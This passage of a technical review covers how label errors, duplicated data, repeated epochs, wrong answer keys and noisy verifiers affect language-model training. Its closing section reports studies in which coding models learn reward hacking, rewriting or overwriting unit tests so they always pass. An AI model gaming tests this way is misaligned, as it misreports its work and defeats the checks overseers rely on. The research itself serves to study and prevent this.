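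The result still illustrates what imitating web text can produce, but current chatbots are trained further after pretraining. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which such training reduced common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, although they expect other false answers to persist. This training works by changing what the model is rewarded for, which a different stopping point cannot do. A model can also score well for truthfulness on TruthfulQA by refusing to answer, so, as *HalluLens* (2025) explains, the benchmark also measures how many answers are informative.

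### Duplicated documents

A run that goes through its dataset once may still show the model the same document many times, because web text contains many duplicates. *Merlin* (2026) cites earlier research that found duplication rates of 6.7% in C4, a large collection of web pages, and 18.6% in a collection of news articles. Removing the duplicates reduced word-for-word memorization about tenfold. Near-copies contribute about 80% as much to memorization as exact copies do.

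Duplication exposes the model to the same annotation error repeatedly, which brings back memorization, and it also changes the frequencies the model learns. If 100 websites copy one article that names Sydney as the capital of Australia, the model trains on 100 wrong labels that all come from one author's mistake. Removing exact copies may not be enough, because *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) finds that differently worded documents with the same meaning increasingly act like duplicates as models become more capable.

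Harm from repetition can peak at an intermediate number of copies. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026), Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues kept repeated documents at 10% of the training tokens and varied how many documents made up that 10%. Repeating many documents a few times did relatively little harm, as did repeating very few documents thousands of times. The harm was greatest at about 1,400 repeats for a model with 34 million parameters and 155 for one with 344 million. At 155 repeats, the larger model did only as well as a model trained without repetition using 67% as much computation.

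Limited capacity may explain the peak. A model can memorize a tiny set of documents using little of its capacity, and it cannot memorize a very large set after a few exposures. With a set of intermediate size, it can memorize enough to interfere with what it learns from the other 90% of the text. Chudnovsky and colleagues reproduced the same peak in a simple linear model that had to trade its fit to the repeated examples against its accuracy on new ones.

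### When repeated passes bring back memorization

Single-pass training is becoming harder to sustain. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) cites estimates that web text grows by 3% a year while pretraining compute quadruples. Developers can instead train on the same text several times. In Chai and Xiong's experiments, a token in a second pass was worth 87% to 102% as much as a fresh one. Repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones after four or five passes in runs of up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes in runs of 300 tokens per parameter.

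They also measured how much higher the loss is after $R$ passes over $U$ distinct tokens than after training on fresh text for just as long. In bits per byte of text, the difference was about

$$0.0203 \left(\frac{(R-1)\,N}{U}\right)^{1.07}.$$

With five distinct tokens per parameter, four passes cost 0.012 bits per byte and sixteen passes cost 0.066.

When the training text is repeated enough times, the loss on held-out text stops falling and begins to rise, as in the familiar late phase of training. The table shows when this happened in experiments by Chai and Xiong and in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

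| Experiment | Distinct training data | Parameters | Epochs at lowest held-out loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chai and Xiong | 1 billion tokens of web text | 127 million | 15.3 |
| Chai and Xiong | 1 billion tokens of web text | 2 billion | 3.6 |
| Chai and Xiong | 2.5 tokens of web text per parameter | 23 million to 1.2 billion | 3.7–4.4 |
| Chai and Xiong | 2.5 tokens of code per parameter | 23 million to 1.2 billion | 2.5–3.1 |
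| Chen and colleagues | 75 million tokens of web text | 150 million | 16 |
| Chen and colleagues | The same, with 15% of input tokens replaced at random | 150 million | 28 |

Larger models reach the turning point sooner if the amount of text stays the same, but not if the amount grows with the model. Code can be repeated fewer times than web text without harm, probably because it is already more repetitive.

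The numbers do not transfer well between training recipes. The models with 2 billion and 150 million parameters both had half a token per parameter, yet their best epochs were 3.6 and 16. Chai and Xiong used no weight decay, while Chen and colleagues used some, and the optimizers and learning-rate schedules also differed. *Pre-training under infinite compute* found that standard recipes overfit after too many epochs, and that the best weight decay for its most oversized models was 30 times the usual value. Replacing some input tokens at random, as in the last row, also delays overfitting, because the model rarely sees exactly the same input twice. It lowered the best loss from 4.02 to 3.84.

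The order of the repetitions also matters. When Chai and Xiong showed a model each portion of the data several times in a row, instead of once per pass, held-out loss rose by up to 0.46 bits per byte. The difference between the loss on seen and unseen text almost vanished, so an engineer who checked only that difference for signs of memorization would have missed the rise in held-out loss.

None of these experiments on repeated passes planted false statements, so they show when models begin to memorize text in general, but not how soon models repeat its errors. A model that memorizes a page will probably memorize its errors too. Stopping at the lowest held-out loss should limit this for errors that appear on only one page, but it does not protect against popular misconceptions, because the held-out text contains them as well.

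## Reinforcement learning with wrong answer keys

After pretraining a language model, developers often train it by reinforcement learning on problems with known answers, such as mathematics exercises. Training can repeat the same problems many times, so a wrong answer key can affect the model repeatedly, as a wrong label did in the image experiments. But the model trains on its own answers rather than on the key, which only determines which answers earn a reward.

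### How a model learns from its own answers

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, the model writes out its reasoning and a final answer, and a program called a verifier compares that answer with the key. A match earns a reward of 1, and anything else earns 0. A widely used algorithm for turning these rewards into updates is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which repeats four steps:

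1. The model generates a group of $G$ responses to one problem, often 8 or 16.
2. The verifier gives each response $i$ a reward $r_i$.
3. The algorithm computes each response's advantage, which is the difference between its reward and the group's average reward $\bar{r}$, divided by the standard deviation $s$ of the group's rewards:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}.$$

4. An update makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

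Most versions also clip updates to limit how much each one can change a response's probability. Some add a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point.

Suppose the problem is to count the edges of a cube. The right answer is 12. In eight responses, the model answers 12 four times, 8 twice, and 6 and 10 once each. The table shows the advantage of each response under three possible answer keys.

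| Response | Number of responses | Key is 12 (correct) | Key is 8 | Key is 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 | +1.00 | −0.58 | 0 |
| 8 | 2 | −1.00 | +1.73 | 0 |
| 6 or 10 | 2 | −1.00 | −0.58 | 0 |

If a question asks how many edges a cube has, an annotator who counted corners instead might have entered 8 as the key. Training then makes 8 more probable and the right answer, 12, less probable. If the annotator mistyped 12 as 21, no response matches the key, so every reward is 0 and the update is zero. Supervised training would still push the model toward 21, and the model would eventually memorize it.

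### Active and inactive errors

*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls a wrong key active if the model sometimes gives that answer and inactive if it never does. The distinction is a matter of degree. If a model gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, a group of eight responses has a 57% chance of including at least one that matches the key. If it gives that answer 1% of the time, the chance is only 8%. Active errors also reinforce themselves, because each match makes the model more likely to give the wrong answer again.

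Many of the random errors that early stopping handles well in supervised training, such as typos, are therefore nearly harmless in RLVR. The errors that still affect training are mostly mistakes that the model also makes, such as confusing edges with corners. The model already tends to give these answers, so it learns them with little training.

Yang and colleagues compared inactive and active errors by training Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, on 800 mathematics problems. For inactive errors, they replaced keys with text that the model was unlikely to produce. For active errors, they used one of the model's own wrong answers as the key after it had responded. The model's average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 24.8% before training. The table shows the average after training.

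| Wrong keys | Inactive errors | Active errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 38.2% |
| 30% | 38.7% | 37.0% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 35.5% |
| 70% | 36.8% | 35.0% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 21.7% |

Inactive errors waste computation and leave fewer usable problems, but training with 80 correct keys mixed with 720 unusable ones still raised accuracy by 11 points. When 90% of the keys had active errors, the model ended up worse than it started.

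### Why wrongly keyed problems improve at first

Yang and colleagues trained a model with half of the answer keys wrong and measured how often its most common response was the true answer. Early in training, this accuracy rose together on problems with correct keys and problems with wrong keys. Later, it kept improving on the problems with correct keys but lagged on the others. Supervised networks similarly recover the true class of many mislabeled images before they memorize the wrong labels.

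The model uses the same weights for every problem, so learning to count the edges of a prism from a correct key can also help it with the cube. Yang and colleagues describe this effect with a number $\gamma$, the average overlap between the gradient that favors the true answer on a correctly keyed problem and the one that does so on a wrongly keyed problem. The kernel measures the same kind of similarity in supervised training.

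Let $\rho$ be the share of wrong keys, and let $G_c$ and $G_n$ be the average sizes of the advantages on correctly and wrongly keyed problems. On a wrongly keyed problem, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the true answer and the wrong key then changes, on average, in proportion to

$$\gamma(1-\rho)G_c - \rho\,G_n.$$

The true answer gains on the wrong one as long as $\rho$ is below the threshold

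$$\rho_c = \frac{\gamma G_c}{\gamma G_c + G_n}.$$

If $\gamma = 0.5$ and the advantages are equally large, the threshold is one third. Taking both advantages as 1, the expression above is positive with 20% wrong keys (0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2) and negative with 40% (0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1). Above the threshold, the wrong answers eventually become dominant.

The formula also suggests why the two groups of problems diverge later. Once the model always solves a correctly keyed problem, all its responses earn the same reward and their advantages are zero, so $G_c$ shrinks. If $G_c$ falls to half of $G_n$, the threshold in the example drops from 33% to 20%. A run with 25% wrong keys would then start below the threshold and end above it. Similarly, in supervised training, the gradients from correct labels shrink once the network has fitted them.

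The threshold is hard to use for prediction. The proof assumes the balance between the two effects instead of deriving it from the training algorithm. It also covers only the early phase and requires the model to be more likely to give the true answer than the wrong one from the start. Measuring $\gamma$, $G_c$ and $G_n$ would also require knowing which keys are wrong.

### Correcting keys during training

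Online Label Refinement, the method that Yang and colleagues propose, uses the early improvement to correct keys and then continues training. After five epochs, it begins to replace a problem's key with the model's most common answer if that answer was also the most common in the past and the share of responses giving the most common answer has risen by more than 0.05 per epoch on average. For example, if 12 is the most common answer in all of the first five epochs, with 3, 4, 4, 5 and 6 of the eight responses, its share has risen by about 0.09 per epoch, so 12 replaces the wrong key.

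Across the five error rates, the method raised accuracy by an average of 3.6 points with inactive errors and 3.9 points with active ones. It helped most with 50% inactive errors, where accuracy rose from 36.1% to 44.9%, about as high as with 10% errors. With 50% active errors, accuracy rose from 35.5% to 41.9%, and more than 90% of the answers the method selected were correct.

The best waiting time on the mathematics benchmarks was five epochs. A shorter wait made the estimated trend unreliable, and a longer one meant more training on wrong keys. The method therefore depends on the same early window as early stopping. It also depends on the model being right when it grows more confident. If a misconception becomes more common during training, it can meet both conditions and replace a correct key. With 90% active errors, the method brought accuracy to only 25.1%, about where the model had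 started.

Filtering by loss, a common way to find wrong labels in supervised training, keeps only the examples with small losses. With 50% active errors, it cut accuracy from 35.5% to 18.1%. In RLVR, the loss is small when all the responses to a problem earn the same reward, so a small loss is little evidence that the key is right.

### Models that fit wrong keys as easily as right ones

A model's tolerance for wrong keys depends heavily on its earlier training. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, compared Qwen models with Meta's Llama models on mathematics, science and graph puzzles, usually training on 2,048 problems. To create each wrong key, they sampled 96 responses from the model and used its most frequent wrong answer, so training could reward these errors from the start.

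Most models did nearly as well with 30% wrong answer keys as with none. The Qwen models kept improving on mathematics and science with up to 70% wrong keys, whereas Llama's performance on those subjects degraded at 50%. On mathematics, Llama's training reward rose almost equally fast at every error rate, so it fitted wrong keys about as easily as right ones. Qwen also degraded at 50% on the graph puzzles, a kind of problem rare in pretraining text. A model's robustness to wrong keys therefore seems to depend on how well pretraining prepared it for the subject.

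Rahman and colleagues found an early sign of this weakness when training with correct answer keys. They define reward saturation as the first step at which the training reward reaches 99% of its maximum. The table shows results from training on eight mathematics problems, with accuracy measured on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 competition problems.

| Model | Saturation step | Gain on MATH-500 by then |
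|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | 29.7 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 55 | 10.8 points |

Llama quickly learned to produce the eight answers but gained much less on new problems. Neither model improved much after saturation. Models that saturated faster also tended to tolerate fewer wrong keys.

Rahman and colleagues attribute fast saturation to reasoning that doesn't support the final answer. They used another language model to judge whether each response's reasoning justified its answer. On mathematics, the reasoning justified Llama's correct answers much less often than Qwen's, even though Llama's responses were more varied. These scores come from only eight problems at each checkpoint, but an experiment on earlier training supports the explanation. They fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 base model on 43,500 mathematics problems, with either full reasoning traces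 or only the final solutions. They first pretrained some versions further on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text.

When 70% of the answer keys were wrong, the model given both further pretraining and reasoning traces improved the most. The model given reasoning traces without further pretraining did not improve meaningfully, and the model given further pretraining and then only final solutions improved modestly. Rahman and colleagues conclude that training on reasoning traces is necessary under weak supervision in general, but their results suggest that further pretraining mattered at least as much when the keys were wrong.

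### Rewards without an answer key

Some developers avoid wrong keys by computing the reward from the model's own outputs. In majority voting, a response gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches the most common answer among the model's responses. Another method, self-certainty, rewards the model for being confident about each token it writes.

Majority voting can work for a while. In the experiments of Yang and colleagues, it reached 36.9% without any keys, slightly above the 35.5% that ordinary training reached with 50% active errors. But Rahman and colleagues found that only the Qwen models specialized in mathematics improved reliably with it. A general Qwen model with 3 billion parameters improved on science problems at first, then collapsed after about 500 steps. By step 846, it was answering 0 to unrelated questions. In one response, it correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4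 grams of sugar but still gave 0 as its final answer. Because all the responses agreed on 0, each earned the full reward.

Self-certainty led to collapse in every setting tested. Stopping early would have kept a better model in the majority-voting run on science problems, but the collapse was not visible in the reward, which rose as the model's answers became useless.

### The dispute over robustness

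Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) reported in *Spurious Rewards* that wrong keys hardly matter for some models. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on incorrect answers raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by 24.1 points. Random rewards raised it by 21.4 points, and rewards for using the right answer format raised it by 13.8. A later version of the paper reported a gain of 29.1 points with correct keys.

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) found that many of these "incorrect" answers were right. Some problems had several valid answers, of which the original key listed only one, and some answers were in a form that the automatic check did not recognize. Zhu and Kang used GPT-5 Pro to list all valid answers to each problem, compared them with the supposedly wrong keys, and checked samples by hand. They removed 16.4% of the keys, leaving 12,769 problems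 with wrong keys.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with these keys scored 8.5 to 10 points lower than with correct keys on three sets of competition problems, including MATH-500. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format. The loss grew with the share of wrong keys, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%. Five modified versions of GRPO did little to reduce these losses. When each model could try a problem several times, the one trained on wrong keys solved fewer problems than the untrained one.

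The wrong keys came from the same base model's earlier responses, so the model already tended to give those answers. Its average training reward was 149% higher with the wrong keys than with correct ones, so a high or fast-rising reward is not evidence that the keys are right. Benchmark accuracy peaked near step 200 with wrong keys and then declined, whereas with correct keys it kept rising until about step 600. Zhu and Kang trained both models for 600 steps, so stopping early would probably have avoided part of the loss they report, but it could not have produced the improvement that correct keys brought after step 200.

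Random keys did even more damage. When Zhu and Kang used random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 as keys, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's, even though they stopped after two epochs because test runs had collapsed. This is surprising if most such keys are inactive. A possible explanation is that a random number occasionally matches a rare wrong response. If one response in a group of 16 matches, its advantage is $\sqrt{15}$, or about 3.9, so the update strongly reinforces it.

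Human errors did similar harm. Zhu and Kang took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for training models to translate questions into database queries, and found mistakes in 372 (62%). They corrected these by hand, then trained five models with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters on either the original or the corrected examples. The models trained on the original examples scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower on a separately corrected test set. This is the strongest evidence that wrong answer keys matter in practice, because the errors were real and some models were very large.

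### What can explain the conflicting results

Part of the disagreement is about the standard of comparison. Shao and colleagues emphasized how much a model improved over its starting point, while Zhu and Kang emphasized how far it fell short of training on correct keys. A model can do both, so although Rahman and colleagues found that Qwen tolerates 70% wrong keys, it may still score several points lower than it would have with correct ones.

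Rahman and colleagues may also have overestimated Qwen's tolerance. They used an automatic check to identify each model's most frequent wrong answer, and some of these answers may have been correct but written in an unusual form, as in the data from Shao and colleagues. This would favor the stronger model, because its frequent answers are more likely to be right.

Random rewards contain no information about correctness, so any improvement from them must come from what the model already knows. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, describe three competing explanations. The first, from Shao and colleagues, attributes the improvement to clipping, which can amplify habits from pretraining, such as reasoning in code. The second is that Qwen had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the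 rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. The third explanation is that strong models benefit from training on random rewards in general, and that the effect of clipping is too small to explain the gains. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's responses are.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) shows that random rewards can improve a model even when the training problems have no content. In the experiment, a version of OLMo 2 trained on random tokens, with rewards assigned by coin toss. When the prompt also included an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Results were very different without the instruction. The same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, so memorized test problems are unlikely to be the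 whole explanation. Improvement during training is therefore weak evidence that the answer keys are correct.

### A condition based on error rates

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived a simple condition for when learning succeeds despite errors by the verifier. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct responses that earn a reward, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong responses that do. The condition depends on the difference between them:

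$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}.$$

A verifier's $J$ is the share of correct answers it accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. A perfect verifier has $J = 1$, and one that assigns rewards at random has $J = 0$. Gupta and Joshi cite a test on MATH-500 in which a rule-based verifier rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, for a $J$ of about 0.9. A language model verifier rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, for a $J$ of about 0.5.

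On average, a correct response earns $J$ more reward than a wrong one. Let $p$ be the probability that the model answers a problem wrongly. In the simplest version of the theory, $p$ changes according to

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ the standard deviation of the rewards. If $J$ is positive, wrong answers become steadily less probable. If it is zero, they show no overall trend, and if it is negative, they take over. Errors that leave $J$ positive only slow learning down, so a verifier with $J = 0.5$ requires roughly twice as many steps as a perfect one. Rad and colleagues call this an effect on the rate of learning and not on its fate. With a penalty that pulls the model toward its starting point, however, a lower $J$ also lowers the accuracy that training eventually reaches.

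Early stopping has no role in this theory because accuracy never peaks partway through training. It rises throughout if $J$ is positive and falls throughout if $J$ is negative. The errors are random and independent for each response, so the model has no fixed wrong answer to learn. For a similar reason, single-pass pretraining has no late memorization phase.

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python programming problems and flipping rewards at random. The model solved about 12.8% of new problems before training.

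| $J$ | False-positive rate | Correct responses rejected | Accuracy after two epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction of learning changed near $J = 0$, as predicted. The runs were too short to show whether the models with noisy rewards would eventually have caught up. The two rows with $J = 0.3$ also differ somewhat, so $J$ does not capture everything about the errors. In this case, rewarding wrong programs did more harm than rejecting correct ones.

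### When errors depend on the question

A wrong answer key causes the same grading error every time the problem comes up, so the verifier has a different $J$ for each problem. In the cube example, half of the wrong responses were 8.

| Key for the cube problem | TPR | FPR | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (correct) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 21 (inactive error) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 (active error) | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

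Suppose 20% of the problems have an active error like this one and the model is equally accurate on all of them. Over the whole training set, the true-positive rate is 0.8 and the false-positive rate is 0.1, so $J$ is 0.7. An engineer who measured only this average would expect slower but successful learning. But $J$ is negative on the 20% of problems with errors, where the reward favors the wrong answer whenever the model produces it. Whether the model still learns to answer those problems correctly depends on how much it learns from the others. $J$ does not account for this effect, but the threshold of Yang and colleagues is meant to.

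The theory also fails in the opposite direction. When every key is an active error, $J$ is negative on every problem, so accuracy should fall toward zero. But the model Zhu and Kang trained on such keys did far better, roughly matching one rewarded only for format. Rad and colleagues analyze each problem separately, so their equation omits skills that carry over between problems, such as presenting an answer in the required form.

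Methods that correct for known error rates have the same weakness as the average $J$. One of them rescales the rewards to compensate for the verifier's mistakes, assuming that every correct response is equally likely to be rejected. Even when Zhu and Kang gave it the true share of wrong keys, it did not reliably improve on ordinary GRPO, because that share does not identify which keys are wrong.

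Gupta and Joshi use this distinction to reconcile much of the literature. Studies that found RLVR robust mostly flipped rewards at random, while Zhu and Kang used wrong answers that the model itself tended to give. In one study in their survey, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when the rewards for 40% of the questions were flipped, compared with 75.9% without errors. Flipping a question's rewards favors all its wrong answers equally, so it gives the model less of a consistent mistake to learn than a wrong key does. But in the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% of the questions had flipped rewards and the average $J$ was 0.4. A positive average $J$ therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will learn. It offers even less assurance when the model can learn to trigger the verifier's mistakes, because the false-positive rate then rises during training.

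## Long reinforcement-learning runs against an exploitable reward

Unlike in a fixed answer key, the number of errors can grow during a long reinforcement-learning run. The model produces its own training data, so it may discover new kinds of response that earn a reward without doing the intended task, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, suppose a coding model earns a reward when its program passes a set of tests. At first, nearly every program that passes is correct. But if one response happens to overwrite the tests with a line that always reports success, training makes such responses more common.

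Suppose the tests accept every correct program, and the only wrong programs they accept are those that overwrite the tests. Let $J$ be the share of correct programs accepted minus the share of wrong programs accepted. If 1% of wrong programs overwrite the tests, $J$ is 0.99. If training raises that share to 60%, $J$ drops to 0.4. Once every wrong program overwrites the tests, $J$ is zero and the reward no longer favors correct programs, even though nobody has changed the original tests. A learning-speed gap measured early in the run can therefore disappear later.

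### How the true reward rises and falls

The reward used in training is a proxy for the true reward, which is how well the model does what its designers want. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the two diverge. Human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to supply the true reward. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices between pairs of responses. They then trained a language model from the GPT-3 family, using a smaller model's scores as the proxy reward.

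The researchers measured how far training had moved the language model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a starting model $\pi_0$ and a trained model $\pi$, this is

$$\text{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right],$$

the average, over the trained model's responses $y$, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each has become. If every response the model now gives is ten times as probable as before, the divergence is $\ln 10 = 2.3$. With $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$, the true reward gained through reinforcement learning closely followed

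$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d).$$

The table shows this curve for $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$.

| Distance $d$ | KL divergence | True reward gained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2.2 | 5 | 1.52 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 1.79 |
| 9.0 | 80 | 1.10 |
| 12.2 | 148 | 0 |
| 16 | 256 | −1.74 |

The true reward peaks near $d = 4.5$, and the gain falls to zero near $d = 12.2$. For any positive $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and the gain reaches zero at $e \approx 2.7$ times that distance. Without a penalty on divergence, $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, so a run that peaks at step 1,000 would lose its entire gain by about step 2,700. Stopping at half the peak distance keeps 85% of the peak gain, while stopping at twice the peak distance keeps only 61%. It is therefore safer to stop early when the location of the peak is uncertain.

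Larger reward models were harder to exploit. The researchers could use the same $\alpha$ for all of them, while $\beta$ fell smoothly as the reward model grew. If $\beta$ falls from 0.4 to 0.3 in the example, the peak moves from $d = 4.5$ to 10.3 and the best true reward rises from 1.8 to 3.1. The size of the language model made less difference. Versions with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

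These curves are now mainly of historical interest. The formula probably fails very close to the starting point, and the large reward model was only a substitute for human judgment. Gao and colleagues considered their language models too weak to manipulate the reward deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that can. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the Gao study varied the amount of preference data without giving a formula for its effect, and treats divergence and data as separate budgets.

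### Decline during a single pass over preference data

A similar decline can occur when a model trains on a fixed set of preferences. Direct preference optimization and related methods train the model on pairs of responses, one of which people preferred, without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used three such methods to train Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. GPT-4 judged how often the models' summaries were better than those in the dataset.

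When the training only weakly discouraged divergence from the starting model, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter models did best within the first quarter of a single epoch and then got worse. Repetition cannot explain this, because the decline began before the models had seen any pair twice. Rafailov and colleagues argue that the preference data constrain the model too little. A model can fit the recorded preferences in many ways, some of which make poor responses outside the data more probable.

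The 1-billion-parameter model began to decline almost immediately. The largest model was less prone to decline, and with one of the three methods it declined little or not at all. In the reward modeling experiments of Burns and colleagues, by contrast, accuracy fell mainly when the student was much larger than its supervisor. Neither the training loss nor accuracy on the preference pairs was closely related to the quality of the summaries, so neither would have been a good guide to when to stop.

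### A stopping rule based on angles

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a stopping rule that does not require measuring the true reward during training. Goodhart's law is the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

Their argument describes a policy, or way of choosing actions, by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later actions counting less. The policy's total reward is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that action. This lets us treat the frequencies as a point in space and a reward as a direction in which to move it. Some combinations of frequencies are impossible, so the possible points form a solid with flat sides.

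Training starts inside the solid and moves straight in the direction of the proxy reward. If this direction is less than 90° from the true reward's direction, both rewards rise. When training reaches a side of the solid, it can continue only along that side. Each later side turns it further from the proxy's direction, though the proxy reward still rises. The true reward starts to fall if training moves at more than 90° to the true reward's direction.

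Now suppose we know that the angle between the two rewards is at most $\theta$. If training is moving at an angle $\varphi$ to the proxy, its angle to the true reward is at most $\varphi + \theta$, so the true reward cannot fall while $\varphi + \theta \le 90°$. With the proxy scaled to length 1, the proxy reward gained per unit of distance is $\cos\varphi$. The rule is to stop as soon as

$$\frac{\text{gain in proxy reward}}{\text{distance moved}} < \sin\theta.$$

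For $\theta = 20°$, the threshold is 0.34. A stretch of training at 60° to the proxy gains 0.5 per unit and is safe, but one at 80° gains only 0.17, so training should stop before it. If the true angle between the rewards is actually 35°, the stretch at 60° may be at 95° to the true reward and lower that reward.

The guarantee covers every true reward within the angle $\theta$. If the proxy's gain per unit of distance never increases during training, the rule also selects the policy with the best worst-case true reward in that run. If the gain sometimes increases, the rule may stop too soon, but it still prevents a decline in true reward. Underestimating $\theta$ is more serious, because the result can then be as bad as with no stopping rule.

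Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small artificial environments, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares. Without the rule, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. The rule prevented every decline, but on average it lost 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the size and type of environment. In about four-fifths of the experiments, the true reward would not have declined, so stopping early could only reduce it.

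For a language model, the frequencies can only be estimated from samples, which takes a lot of computation and gives noisy results. The bound on the angle is even harder to obtain. Expert judgments of sampled responses could help estimate the angle, but an exploit the model has not yet discovered would not appear in those samples. The estimate could then be too small, and the guarantee would not hold.

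### When reward hacking begins

The curves of Gao and colleagues bend gradually, whereas reward hacking in coding tasks can appear sudden, partly because a self-reinforcing behavior is hard to notice while it is rare. If the odds that a response uses an exploit start at 1 in 10,000 and rise by 10% with every training step, the exploit appears in 1% of responses after 48 steps, 50% after another 48 and 90% after 23 more. During the first 40 steps, checking 100 responses would usually reveal no exploits.

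Hacking can also begin before a model has learned the intended skill. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained two small models, Phi-4-mini with 4 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 with 3 billion, on medium and hard programming problems from LeetCode, a collection of interview exercises. They deliberately gave the models permission to rewrite the tests but never suggested it. The same three phases appeared in five repeated runs of each model:

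- From the first step, many responses rewrote the tests. Most failed, because the new tests included checks that the model's own program could not pass.
- Between about steps 10 and 25, the models mostly tried to solve the problems honestly, with little success.
- From about step 25, they returned to rewriting the tests, now replacing the checks with print statements that always passed. This soon dominated.

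Wu and Tang think the models went back to hacking because honest rewards were scarce. When the problems were easier, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly, but the weaker Llama model still went back to hacking. The honest phase became shorter when they limited how many correct responses could contribute to each update.

A simple calculation shows why scarcity matters. Let $p_c$ be the probability of a correct response to a problem and $p_h$ the probability of a successful hack, both earning a reward of 1, while everything else earns 0. If training directly adjusts the raw output for each kind of response, then

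$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_h}{p_c} \;\propto\; (p_h - p_c)(1 - p_h - p_c).$$

Training favors whichever is more common at the start, honest solutions or hacks. If 1% of responses are hacks, honest solutions extend their lead when 5% of responses are correct, but hacks do when only 0.5% are. In practice, hacks may have a further advantage. Overwriting the tests works on every problem, so each success makes the model more likely to do it on all the others, while learning to solve one problem often helps little with the next. The model then learns the exploit quickly because it is a single shared pattern, whereas the intended skill consists of many separate pieces.

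It is hard to predict when a model will start hacking its reward. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) collected 325 runs of Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on LeetCode problems with known loopholes, and defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the responses hack. A model that hacked more often before training did not necessarily reach onset sooner, and repeated runs of the same setup reached it at different times. Across eight setups, the median onset in five runs differed from the median in five other runs of the same setup by 24% on average. A simulator fitted to ten runs of the smaller model reduced the error to 11%.

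Generating more responses per problem tended to make hacking start earlier, which makes sense if the exploit is initially rare. If one response in 10,000 contains it, a training step on 32 problems has a 5% chance of including it with 16 responses per problem and a 19% chance with 64. Training on easy problems first also led to earlier hacking than many other orders, possibly because correct solutions were rare by the time the model reached the hard ones. Four orders that Deng and colleagues designed and selected using the simulator delayed the onset by an average of 97% compared with four standard ones. They also increased the share of correct programs written without hacking, measured before the onset, by 4.7% in relative terms. The length of the stopping window therefore depends partly on choices made before training.

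Models also differ in how much they gain after they start cheating. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), the true reward plateaued for two Qwen models when they started cheating and dropped for two others. Stopping at that point would have sacrificed little true reward, provided that someone noticed the cheating.

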